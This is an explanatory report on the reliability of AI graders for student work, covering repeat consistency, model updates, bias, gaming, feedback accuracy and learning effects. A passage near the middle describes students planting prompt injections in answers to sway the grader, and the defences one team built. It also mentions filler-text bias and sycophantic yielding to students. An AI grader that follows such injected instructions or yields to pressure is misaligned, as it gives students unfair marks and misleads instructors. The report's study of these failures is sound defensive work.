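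Once an examiner confirms an error in the mark scheme, every student's answer to that question needs regrading with the corrected scheme. Regrading only the students who complain would miss others who lost marks without noticing, and students who matched the faulty answer would keep marks they didn't earn. Later parts that use the result need regrading too, because students who originally had the right answer may have lost follow-through marks even though they continued correctly.

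## Does the same work always get the same mark?

An AI grader may give the same answer a different mark the second time, by chance, because someone has reworded its instructions, or because a new version has replaced the model. Regrading a class with a corrected mark scheme can therefore change marks that the correction should not affect. Marks may also depend on how a student writes as well as what the student knows, and some students will tailor their writing to the AI grader.

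### Grading the same answer again

Repeat consistency is how closely an AI grader's marks agree when it grades the same answer more than once. The OpRaise team tested this in their full paper, *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026). The three models each marked 165 of the psychology assignments five times with unchanged instructions. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro had four OpenAI models grade 23 students' machine-learning homework five times. The homework combined code, plots and written analysis.

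| AI grader | Work | Same result on all five runs | Spread of marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Psychology | 99.4% (degree class) | 0.02 marks on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Psychology | 98.2% (degree class) | 0.11 marks on average |
| GPT-5.4 | Psychology | 86.7% (degree class) | 1.54 marks on average |
| GPT-4.1 | Machine learning | 65.2% (total mark) | 1.0 point at most |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Machine learning | 47.8% (total mark) | 3.0 points at most |
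| GPT-5 | Machine learning | 13.0% (total mark) | 5.0 points at most |
| GPT-5 mini | Machine learning | 13.0% (total mark) | 6.5 points at most |

When grading the same work repeatedly, GPT-5.4 gave 22 of the 165 psychology assignments more than one degree class, while Gemini did so for one. In the machine-learning course, GPT-5 gave three of the 23 students the same total every time. An unchanged total is a strict test, because a change in any question's mark can change it. If each of ten questions keeps its mark 96% of the time, independently of the others, the total stays the same about two thirds of the time.

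AlGhamdi had Claude regrade 15 of the handwritten computer graphics exams in a fresh session. The two totals differed by 0.78 marks out of 20 on average and by 2 at most, and no student's grade changed. That is reassuring, but if one exam in ten normally changed grade, a sample of 15 would still show no changes about a fifth of the time. The two runs also disagreed on 4% of the multiple-choice items, even though Claude only had to read the student's selection.

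Variation between runs also makes it hard for students to tell whether a revision has helped. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), the same model scored each finished AI-written project three times. All three scores matched for only 12% of projects, and the scores differed by almost four percentage points on average. About half of the changes in score after a revision were no larger than the grader's variation between runs.

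Human graders also give the same work different marks. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025) found that repeated runs of one model agreed more closely than different human graders did, or even the same human grader across two sessions.

Some published figures make repeat consistency look better than it is. *CodEv* (2025) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.971 for Llama 3.1 8B over 20 repeats, but that is the reliability of the average of all 20 marks, and a student would normally get only one. If $R_k$ is the reliability of the average of $k$ marks, the reliability of a single mark is

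$$R_1 = \frac{R_k}{k - (k-1)R_k} = \frac{0.971}{20 - 19 \times 0.971} \approx 0.63$$

Regrading also tests only the last step of an assessment. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI system that questions students about their programs and grades the transcript. Regrading the same transcript changed the score very little compared with the differences between students. But students' scores on two separate oral exams had a correlation of only 0.31. The exams covered different programs, so some of the difference must reflect how well the student understood each one, but the change in questions may also have affected the scores.

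### Why identical settings can give different marks

A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved when the software picks each token. If $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of choosing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives an answer 5 marks with probability 0.19, 6 marks with probability 0.41 and 7 marks with probability 0.40. Two runs will give the same mark only 36% of the time. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so it gives 6 every time, even though 6 was only slightly more likely than 7.

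Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical output either. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. Companies that host models process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

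Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much of the variation in scores between runs comes from temperature. Twelve models each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times at a temperature of 0.7. Testing eleven of the models again at temperature 0 showed that random sampling had caused 38% to 100% of that variation, depending on the model. Only one model gave the same scores every time at temperature 0.

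Some newer models don't allow a temperature of 0. The GPT-5 models in the machine-learning course required a temperature of at least 1, and Hajizada and colleagues blame this for the models' poor consistency. That is plausible, but the models also differed in other ways, and GPT-4.1 mini changed about half the students' totals without that restriction.

### A steady mark can be wrong every time

A grader that gave every essay 62 would be perfectly consistent but unable to tell good essays from bad ones. Gemini 3 Flash has a milder form of this problem. Its repeated marks for a psychology assignment had a standard deviation of only 0.01, but at Manchester Metropolitan its marks differed from the examiners' by an average of 8.6. In the repeat test, it gave 99.4% of assignments the same degree class on all five runs, but in the main test it matched the examiners' class on only 44%.

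Corsi and colleagues see one use for a grader that is consistent but inaccurate. If it always gives the same work the same mark, an exam board can use it as a fixed reference for checking whether its examiners have become stricter or more generous from year to year. This works only if the board can keep the same model running.

### New instructions and new versions

The same team tested 27 sets of instructions on the psychology essays, and the wording affected the size of the models' errors. Gemini's typical error (the root-mean-square gap from the examiners' marks) ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks, Claude's from 10.5 to 11.7 and GPT-5.4's from 8.8 to 9.5. The best instructions were different for each model, and instructions that worked well at one university often did badly at another. Giving Gemini the full mark scheme increased its average error by 1.26 marks, but the scheme made almost no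 difference to the other two models. In mathematics and science, though, a detailed scheme usually helps.

Even with the same instructions, an AI grader's marks can depend on which other students' work is in the conversation. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) compared grading each software engineering submission separately with grading them one after another in the same chat. The continuing chat changed the marks and lowered the model's success rate at identifying the top fifth of submissions from 42% to 33% or 25%, depending on the order of the submissions. This supports the usual advice to start a fresh chat for each student, and may help explain the 11-mark difference between chats in the bioscience study by Kay and colleagues.

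A new version of a model can change a whole class's marks. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays, which are marked out of 1,000.

| Change of model | Change in the average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

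If a school switched from grading with Sonnet 4.5 to grading with Sonnet 4.6 between two year groups, marks would fall by about three quarters of a standard deviation, even if the students wrote equally well. The school could not have predicted this drop from the previous Sonnet update, which raised marks. It also may not be able to keep using the old version. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 in the middle of the study.

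A school can detect such changes by keeping a fixed set of essays and having both versions grade them. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect each of the four larger changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change reliably took about 100 essays. If examiners have also marked the 100 essays, the school can use their marks to correct each version's average. In 95% of the simulations, this correction brought the false 133-point fall to within 13 points of zero. All the models ran on one company's platform, so its software could have caused some of the differences.

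*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four sizes of the Qwen3 model and four successive MiniMax releases as judges of AI outputs, not student work. On one set of comparisons, the smallest Qwen3 was 46% accurate and the next size up was 62% accurate. On another set, the largest Qwen3 was slightly less accurate than the smallest. None of the MiniMax updates brought a reliable improvement. A school could not assume an update was harmless just because accuracy stayed the same, since two versions can make the same number of errors on different students.

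Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter*, varied the rating scale, the level of detail in the instructions and the model. In one task, ten models rated how toxic or how positive sentences were, and the researchers converted all the ratings to a scale from 1 to 7. Changing only the original scale shifted the average by up to 0.93 points. A scale from −3 to 3 produced especially high toxicity ratings, probably because zero looks like "neutral" rather than the middle of the scale. Most designs still came close to the human average, with a mean deviation of 0.11 points.

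In the other task, the models judged answers to very hard questions after being given the correct answers. They were right 96.5% of the time on average. Switching models changed the share of errors that were too lenient by as much as 56 percentage points, but that is only about a dozen verdicts, since an average design made about 21 errors in 600. The true error rate may be higher. Wherever at least 90% of the designs agreed, the researchers took the majority verdict as correct, so they would have missed any error that nearly all the designs shared.

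### Averaging several gradings

The usual remedy for inconsistent marks is to grade the work several times and take the average. How much this helps depends on whether the gradings make the same errors. Suppose the error in each grading has a standard deviation of $s$ marks and the errors of any two gradings have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the average of $k$ gradings is

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[k s^2 + k(k-1) r s^2\right] = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

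More gradings shrink only the second term in the final bracket. With $s = 6$ and $r = 0.6$, the average of five gradings has a typical error of

$$6\sqrt{0.6 + \frac{0.4}{5}} \approx 4.9 \text{ marks}$$

| Number of gradings | Typical error if $r = 0.6$ | Typical error if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 1.3 |

Averaging any number of gradings would still leave an error of at least about 4.6 marks. It also would not correct leniency if every grading is equally lenient.

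Errors are most strongly correlated between repeated gradings by the same model. Yang and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models on one set of comparisons and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. In the Brazilian essay study, variation between runs made up 7.8% of the total variation in marks, and this is the only part that repeating the same model can average out. Differences in the models' overall strictness made up 16.7%, and differences in how they marked particular essays made up another 14.3%.

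Using different models helps more, but less than their number suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim measured shared errors when models chose the better of two AI-written responses. Their ten judges were five small models with two sets of instructions each, and the average correlation between errors was 0.206. The number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information is

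$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.206} \approx 3.5$$

Three much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the same formula, they were worth only about 1.4 independent judges, although they came from different companies. Adding weaker models can provide more independent information, but it also adds errors. When Hossain and colleagues combined six strong models with five weak ones, the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

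The psychology essays show the same thing with student work. Measured against the examiners' marks, the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.93. With $r = 0.91$ and three models, the formula predicts that averaging will reduce the typical error by only about 3%, from roughly 9.6 marks to 9.3, which matches the actual error of 9.3. If the errors had been independent, the average's error would have been below 6.

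Some of that shared error comes from the examiners. If an examiner marks an essay five marks too low, all three models will look five marks more generous than they are. After allowing for the examiner's mark, Corsi and colleagues still found correlations of 0.74 to 0.78 between the models' errors. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the essays, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. The models also agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the examiners, so their agreement was not evidence that the mark was right.

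Averaging is still useful when a university doesn't know which model suits its essays. The best model differed from one university to another, but the average did about as well as the best model at each.

Looking at where models disagree may be more useful. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models blind-grade 1,151 AI-written answers to school and textbook physics questions. Sending a human the 20% of answers with the widest spread of marks would have covered 59% of the total error. This worked because most of the questions had one right answer, so when two models disagreed, at least one had to be wrong. On physics essays, wider disagreement went with slightly smaller errors, and choosing essays for review this way would have been worse than choosing at random.

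### Marks for different groups of students

An AI grader can be consistent for each student and still treat groups of students differently. Comparing AI and human marks can't show by itself which of them is biased. Let $a_g$ be the average amount by which the AI grader over-marks group $g$, and $h_g$ the same figure for examiners. The comparison measures only the difference:

$$\text{average AI mark} - \text{average human mark} = a_g - h_g$$

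If examiners give second-language writers two marks too few and the AI grader treats them fairly, the AI grader will appear to favour them by two marks. If the AI grader has learned the examiners' bias from their marks, the difference will be zero and both will appear fair.

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) examines 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test by speakers of eleven first languages. The official results placed each essay in one of three bands. Within every band, an open-weight model trained on marked essays gave higher marks to speakers of European languages and lower marks to speakers of East Asian languages. The mix of languages in its training essays didn't explain the pattern. But each band covers a range of ability, and the paper doesn't establish whether the European-language speakers in each band wrote better English.

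Error in the human marks can create such a gap even without broad bands. Suppose two groups average 65 and 60, and the examiners' marks have a reliability of 0.70. Among essays that an examiner has given 62, the expected true quality is

$$65 + 0.70 \times (62 - 65) = 62.9$$

in the stronger group and

$$60 + 0.70 \times (62 - 60) = 61.4$$

in the weaker one. A perfectly fair AI grader would therefore give the stronger group 1.5 marks more on essays with the same human mark. A second, independent human mark for each TOEFL essay would help separate this effect from bias.

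A cleaner test changes how an answer is written but keeps its content the same. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, 2026) did this with 180 constructed student responses in mathematics, programming and essay writing, adding grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing. Two open-source models showed significant bias on the essays for all three changes, despite instructions to avoid it. The effects ranged from 0.64 to 4.25 standard deviations.

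An effect of 4.25 standard deviations is huge, but we can't tell from it how many marks students would lose. If the unchanged essays all received nearly the same mark, the standard deviation of those marks would be small, and a modest loss of marks would look like an enormous effect. Whether the loss is unfair depends on the mark scheme. Taking marks off for grammar may be reasonable in an English exam, but not in a history exam that rewards only knowledge and argument.

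Dialect may also affect marks. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. Reward models don't mark exams, but they help shape the language models that do. On average, the reward models agreed with human preferences four percentage points less often for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream white American English. They also often preferred the mainstream version of a text.

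There is less evidence on ethnic groups. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) cites earlier work in which three essay-scoring models each had different biases related to gender, race and socioeconomic status. It also cites a study of GPT-4 that found no significant difference in bias by gender or first language. The large public essay collections that Sunkavalli used contain no demographic information, so researchers can't use them alone to test for ethnic bias.

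Removing names and personal details from scripts protects students from one kind of bias. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Warr gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical pieces of writing with different descriptions of the student. Scores tended to be lower when the description mentioned a low-income background or an under-performing public school. That model is long out of date, but an AI grader rarely needs such information.

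A model can sometimes infer a student's background from the writing, even when the script is anonymous. Corsi and colleagues review earlier studies that found the largest biases when the model inferred the background correctly. Kucia and colleagues suggest that leaving the background out may also have a drawback, because a model that isn't told it is marking a language learner may apply the standard of an idealised native speaker. A mark scheme can address this by stating the expected standard of English, without describing any individual student.

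### Work written to please the machine

Students could exploit automated graders long before ChatGPT. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built a program that turned a few keywords into grammatical but meaningless essays. Commercial scoring software gave high marks to some of these essays, which had plenty of the long sentences and rare words that the software rewarded.

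A modern language model is much less likely to give nonsense a high mark, but the AI marks for the psychology essays were still more closely related to surface features of the writing than the examiners' marks were. Of the 33 features that Corsi and colleagues measured, 20 correlated significantly with the combined AI marks and only five with the examiners' marks. The difference was clear at Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan but not at Nottingham. These are correlations, so they don't show that a student would gain marks by using longer words.

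An experiment with padding gives more direct evidence, although it also used AI-written answers. Yang and colleagues added the same harmless filler text to answers and measured how often it biased the verdict. The rate was 55% for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 13% for the MiniMax models. Better models were biased less often, but 13% is still a lot if a student can easily add the filler.

A student can also write instructions to the grader into an answer, which is called prompt injection. An AI grader receives its own instructions and the student's answer as one long text, so it may follow the student's instructions too. An examiner who reads only the final mark may never see the attempt, unlike the sycophancy in TrussTutor-Bench, where students openly argued with the model. Hajizada and colleagues cite experiments in which such text changed AI-assisted marks, and a language-processing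 course with more than 1,000 students where attempts to manipulate the grader were a problem. Other attacks echo the wording of the mark scheme, which makes them hard to distinguish from a good answer that uses the right terms.

Hajizada and colleagues built several defences into their grader. The software separates the student's text from the instructions, removes invisible characters, flags suspicious submissions for review, and accepts only marks within the permitted range. They tested these defences on synthetic submissions, which can't show how often real students would try an attack or how inventive they would be.

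The limit on marks stops a student from getting 15 out of 10 but not from getting an undeserved 10. Averaging several gradings also offers little protection, because each one is based on the same manipulated text and may contain the same error. In the live course, instructors reviewed every AI mark before students saw it. That check works only if the instructor reads the student's answer, since a manipulated grader can write a convincing comment for a wrong mark.

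## Is AI feedback accurate, and does it help students learn?

An AI grader's comment can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with the grader. Hsu, Tang and Yen (2025), in *MathEDU*, give a problem about two trains of equal length travelling in the same direction at 46 and 36 km/h. The faster train takes 144 seconds to pass the slower one, and the question is how long each train is. One student converted the difference of 10 km/h to metres per second and wrote

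$$10 \times \frac{5}{18} \times 144 = 400 \text{ m}$$

That is the length of both trains together, so each is 200 metres long.

Whether an AI grader's comment is true, whether it explains the mark and whether the student improves are separate questions. Suppose an examiner gives a student's answer two marks out of three. An AI grader might also give two but attribute the lost mark to the unit conversion, which was correct. Or it might praise the conversion, which is accurate but doesn't tell the student why they lost a mark. It might also explain the mistake correctly but deduct two marks instead of one. Even a correct explanation doesn't help a student who ignores it, or who corrects this answer and makes the same mistake the next week.

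### When the mark and the comment disagree

*PyEvalAI* (Wandel, Stotko and colleagues, 2025) checked marks and comments separately. At the University of Bonn, 20 computer science students preparing for an exam in numerical methods submitted 277 answers, some in text and some in code. An open-weight model, Mistral Large, compared each answer with a sample solution and returned a mark and a comment, usually within a minute or two. Tutors then reviewed every mark and comment and corrected what they thought was wrong.

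| | Tutors kept the comment | Tutors changed the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Tutors kept the mark | 160 (57.8%) | 22 (7.9%) |
| Tutors changed the mark | 24 (8.7%) | 71 (25.6%) |

A bad mark usually came with a bad comment. Tutors changed the comment 75% of the time when they changed the mark, but only 12% of the time when they kept it. If a university corrected only the marks, students would still receive the original versions of the 93 comments that these tutors changed, about a third of all comments.

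Tutors may have rewritten some of the AI's comments because they were vague or incomplete, not because they were false. But the tutors saw the AI's version before deciding, so they may also have accepted some mistakes.

### Finding a mistake and explaining it

The trains problem comes from a set of 4,048 answers by six university students. Three experts in mathematics education identified the wrong steps and commented on them. About 75% of the answers were correct, so a grader that marked every answer correct would have been right about 75% of the time. Llama 3 70B was right 84% of the time. A much smaller Llama model, trained on marked answers and also given a worked solution, was right 92% to 93% of the time.

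Both models did far worse at picking out the wrong step. For 23% to 32% of the wrong answers, the large one named exactly the step the experts had marked, and the small one did so for 40% to 43%. The experts then rated the models' comments from 0 (no help) to 3 (clear and effective guidance). The small model averaged 1.01, although it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, while Llama 3 70B averaged 1.61. OpenAI's o1-mini scored highest, at 1.82.

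The comments were best when the student had been unable to do the problem at all. o1-mini's comments averaged 2.55 on these answers, compared with 1.65 on answers with calculation errors. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the model could solve the problem and explain its own solution without following the student's reasoning. When students showed their working, models often mistook arithmetic slips for errors in method, and sometimes "corrected" steps that were right.

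For each of four models, the researchers found no significant link between success at solving a problem and success at judging an answer to it, finding the error or writing a comment. But the error-finding tests appear, from the percentages, to have used only about 160 wrong answers, which is too few to rule out a moderate link. The measure of comment quality was also crude, since it counted the words that the model's comment shared with an expert's.

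These models are all old. Current ones find mistakes in tidy work much more reliably, as the truss problems showed, but progress on essays looks slower. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026), an expert judged 60 economics essays on 35 points each. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched about 86% of the expert's judgements, hardly more than the 85% for the older GPT-4o. Neither test rated explanations the way the mathematics experts did.

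Accurate feedback can still be poor teaching. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) cites research showing that language models tend to be too direct and sometimes reveal the answer too early. According to NCIEA's *Evaluating Generative AI Feedback in Classroom Assessment*, ChatGPT can overwhelm students because it often makes many comments without indicating which matters most.

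### Better essays, same test scores

Lu and colleagues also ran the most informative recent experiment on whether feedback helps. In an introductory economics course at an American university, 354 students each wrote a draft, received comments from a teaching assistant and revised it. For one group, the assistants also saw AI suggestions, which they could use, edit or ignore. The groups swapped for the second assignment. The experiment therefore compares teaching assistants with and without AI help. It doesn't test AI comments that no human has checked.

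One student wrote that a tax would reduce the demand for water, when it would reduce the quantity demanded. An assistant working alone stated the correction, while one with AI help asked the student to explain the difference between the two terms and suggested drawing a graph. Assistants also wrote more with the AI suggestions, at 286 words of feedback per essay compared with 157 without them.

Students whose assistants had AI help raised their average score from 47% on the first draft to 69% on the final draft, while the others went from 50% to 67%. After adjusting for first-draft scores and other differences, Lu and colleagues put the benefit at five percentage points. They report an effect size of 0.50 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile. But final-draft scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, so five points is about 0.3 standard deviations.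 They probably got 0.50 by dividing the benefit by the smaller variation that remained after the adjustments.

GPT-4o scored the drafts using the same procedure that produced the suggestions. If it wrongly decided that an essay lacked an idea, and the assistant passed this on, the student could gain credit for adding a sentence about something the essay already covered. Some of the five points may have been gained this way.

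The day after the final draft was due, students could take a quiz on the same economics material. The graders didn't know which feedback each student had received. The AI-assisted group did no better on the quiz, with an estimated difference of −0.7 percentage points (95% interval roughly −2.1 to 0.7).

There is a catch in that estimate, because it compares students whose final drafts were equally good. Any learning that came from writing a better draft would disappear from the comparison. The paper's figures allow a rough correction. AI help raised draft scores by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each extra unit of draft score went with 0.09 more on the quiz, so the missing benefit is about

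$$0.05 \times 0.09 = 0.0045$$

or less than half a percentage point. Adding it back still leaves no gain. Lu and colleagues think one revision may offer too little practice on each idea to produce a difference.

### Against a teacher, or against nothing

In the PyEvalAI study, too, students raised their marks when they resubmitted an answer, but the improvement is hard to interpret. When students stopped after two attempts at an exercise, the second was better than the first in 36 of 43 cases. When they made a third attempt, the second had been better than the first in 11 cases and worse in 10. Students tend to stop when they are happy with their mark, so their last attempt will usually have a good one. The study also had no comparison group without AI feedback.

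In *Man vs Machine*, Chevalier, Orzech and Stankov (2024) tested how feedback affected students' scores on their next assignment. They randomly gave 110 economics undergraduates in London comments from an instructor, ChatGPT 3.5 or ChatGPT 4, without telling them which. The assignments built on each other (a research proposal led to a project, for example), and the staff member who graded them didn't know which comments each student had received. Students with comments from ChatGPT 3.5 later scored up to 0.25 standard deviations lower than those with human comments. The study found no such drop in scores with ChatGPT 4, but with fewer than 40 students per group on average, it could have missed a modest one.

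In *Assessing student perceptions and use of instructor versus AI-generated feedback* (2024), teachers' comments also led to larger score improvements on a programming task than AI feedback did. In an online experiment, *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026), participants learned as much from AI feedback as from fixed comments by educators, but no more, even though they found the AI feedback clearer and more motivating.

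Feedback does better when it is compared with no feedback. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to one of four groups for twelve mathematics problems. One group received no feedback, and the others received AI feedback that was always correct, wrong half the time or always wrong. Learners answered the same questions before and after the lesson. Surprisingly, learners whose feedback was always wrong gained more than those with no feedback, as did those whose feedback was always correct.

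Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the mistakes and worked harder as a result. The learners did spend more time on the tasks and report more confusion. The group with half its feedback wrong showed no significant gain, perhaps because occasional mistakes are harder to spot than constant ones. The study used only twelve problems and an immediate retest, so it can't show what months of unreliable feedback would do.

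*How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) combined 41 studies with 4,813 students. On average, students with AI feedback performed 0.25 standard deviations better than those with human feedback, but the 95% interval ran from −0.11 to 0.60. The researchers conclude that AI feedback is potentially as effective as human feedback. The interval is consistent with that conclusion, but also with a substantial advantage for AI. The average is also of limited use to a teacher because results varied widely between studies. In the studies on language and writing, about 95% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance.

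Published results may also overstate AI's benefits. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* examined 1,840 results from 67 earlier meta-analyses of AI in education and found strong signs of severe publication bias, meaning disappointing results were less likely to be published.

### Comments that students don't use

Most students don't use the feedback they get, which limits how much it can help them. Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter*, followed 13,037 university students who were writing learning resources for their courses. When the software only displayed AI comments, the estimated chance that a student took them up was 14.1%. It was 26.2% when the software asked students to select suggestions, judge their relevance and discuss them with the AI, and 0.1% when students had to start the conversation themselves.

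Students who had to choose and judge also submitted better work than the other two groups. However, different cohorts used the three versions at different times, so something else may have changed between them. Alsaiari and colleagues also measured the quality of the work that received the comments, not what students could do later without help.

### What students think of an AI grader

*The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) tested whether students trust an AI grader more when they know how it works. In a randomised trial, 155 students in an introductory computing course explained code in plain English, and a GPT-4 grader responded immediately. All the students knew the grader was an AI, but one group also learned how accurate it had been on real answers and that it looked for overall meaning instead of keywords.

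On a scale from −2 to 2, the informed group agreed more strongly that the grading was accurate (0.90 against 0.59). That isn't very surprising, since they had just read that it was about as accurate as human grading. It was also the only significant difference among nine survey questions. If the explanation had no effect and the questions were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one significant difference.

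Students in both groups were fairly willing to let the AI grade their exams (0.78 with the explanation and 0.84 without), and slightly more willing to use it to prepare for them. Opinion was evenly split on whether instant AI feedback was better than waiting a week for a human's, with answers averaging almost exactly zero, although the researchers say students preferred the AI feedback. In written comments, some students said the grader was fine for practice but wanted a human to check marks that counted. Among students who either described a bad experience or said they had none, more than a quarter complained that the grader was too strict.

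AI feedback can also help students as a group even when many of them are not satisfied with it. Orgill and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a GPT model checked students' proofs and chose from a set of ready-made comments. Students with access to it wrote proofs that scored 11% higher, but only about half were satisfied with it.

### Markly: the teacher decides what students see

Tushara (2026), in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays*, describes Markly, a tool built by Singapore's education ministry that drafts comments on content and points out language errors. According to the ministry, teachers review, edit or reject the suggestions before students see any feedback, and they remain responsible for it. Tushara reports that geography teachers in secondary schools and junior colleges can now use Markly, and that some secondary schools are trying it for English, history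 and social studies.

Ghazali Abdul Wahab, who teaches English at Canberra Secondary School, first marked three to five scripts in detail so that Markly could imitate his marking style. When the Straits Times visited, his class of 15-year-olds was on the sixth draft of a social media post, about two weeks after finishing the first. He estimated that six rounds take practically a whole term when he marks by hand and three weeks with Markly.

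That is one teacher's estimate of how quickly drafts come back, not of how many hours he works. The economics experiment is a reason for caution, because its teaching assistants said AI suggestions made them quicker, but the software's records showed they spent about as long on each essay as before. The ministry is still collecting feedback from schools and hasn't decided how Markly will be used long term.

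Ghazali doesn't use Markly's grading feature because he wants students to concentrate on improving their work. He gives the grade himself at the end. AI marks for essays often differ from examiners' marks, so using the AI only for feedback makes its mistakes easier to correct. One of his students, Chloe Loh, said the AI sometimes uses complicated terms, whereas her teacher knows her weak spots and explains things in a way she understands.

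### Who notices a wrong comment?

Feedback on practice work can contain more errors than exam marking and still be worth having, especially if the student would otherwise get none. A wrong comment on a practice essay wastes some of the student's time and perhaps leads to a worse draft, but the student can ask the teacher, try again or get different advice on the next draft. A wrong exam mark may be permanent, and marking other students correctly does not undo the harm to that student.

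How many more depends on whether students notice the errors. Suppose a comment is correct with probability $p$. A correct comment helps by an amount $b$, and a wrong one that the student believes does harm $h$. Students spot a wrong comment with probability $d$, in which case it does no harm. Feedback then helps on average if

$$p\,b > (1-p)(1-d)\,h$$

If a wrong comment does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, students who spot 60% of wrong comments benefit when at least 45% of all comments are correct. Students who spot only 15% of wrong comments need about 63% of all comments to be correct.

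Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 177 college students and adults learned statistics with a chatbot that Tiffany Li and colleagues had programmed to make certain mistakes. Participants had a textbook and a search engine, and could earn a small bonus for reporting errors. On average, they had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting one. Those who saw the errors answered 25% to 30% of the related practice problems correctly, compared with 60% to 66% for those who didn't.

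The errors most harmed participants who knew least about the subject. Many checked an answer only if it conflicted with something they already knew, and beginners know too little to notice many conflicts. In the experiment by Steinbach and colleagues, too, learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback. A beginner reading a comment has little to check it against, much like an AI grader that has no reference answer for a problem it can't solve.

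Errors in feedback are harder to notice when the feedback is well written. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) distinguishes obvious mistakes in statistics feedback from convincing ones. Most students would notice if a question about dogs and cats produced a comment about birds and fishes, but a well-written, wrong explanation of a statistical concept can "silently" leave them with a false idea. In *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025), some programming students thought an incorrect comment on code was perfect.

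The most harmful mistake may be telling students that a wrong answer is right. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites an earlier study by Li and colleagues, who found that students have more trouble detecting such errors, probably because a student who gets full marks moves on, while one whose correct answer is rejected has a reason to look again. AI graders are often too generous when they have no model answer. The teaching assistants in the economics course preferred an AI that was too strict, because they could check an error it flagged more easily than find one it had missed.

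Li suggests introducing chatbots only after the class has learned the basics of a concept. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) recommends that a system report when it can't solve a question or determine whether an answer is correct. That would help, but only when the system can detect its uncertainty. In the Physics Olympiad study, GPT-5.5's confidence was high for most of the marks it got badly wrong.

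## How reliable must an AI grader be before its marks count?

When marks count towards a result, an AI grader's average error matters less than the number of students its errors put on the wrong side of a grade boundary. A four-mark error makes no difference to a student who passes by twenty marks, but it can fail a student who should have passed by three.

### Three marks above the pass mark

Suppose a student's work deserves three marks more than the pass mark, meaning that experienced examiners would give it that mark on average. The AI grader is neither lenient nor harsh overall, and its errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ marks. The student fails if the error takes away more than three marks, which happens with probability

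$$P(\text{fail}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{3}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. With an error of 4 marks, the student fails about 23% of the time. With an error of 2 marks, it is about 7%. The table gives the same calculation for other students.

| Marks deserved above the pass mark | Error of 2 marks | Error of 3 marks | Error of 4 marks |
|---|---|---|---|
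| 1 | 31% | 37% | 40% |
| 3 | 7% | 16% | 23% |
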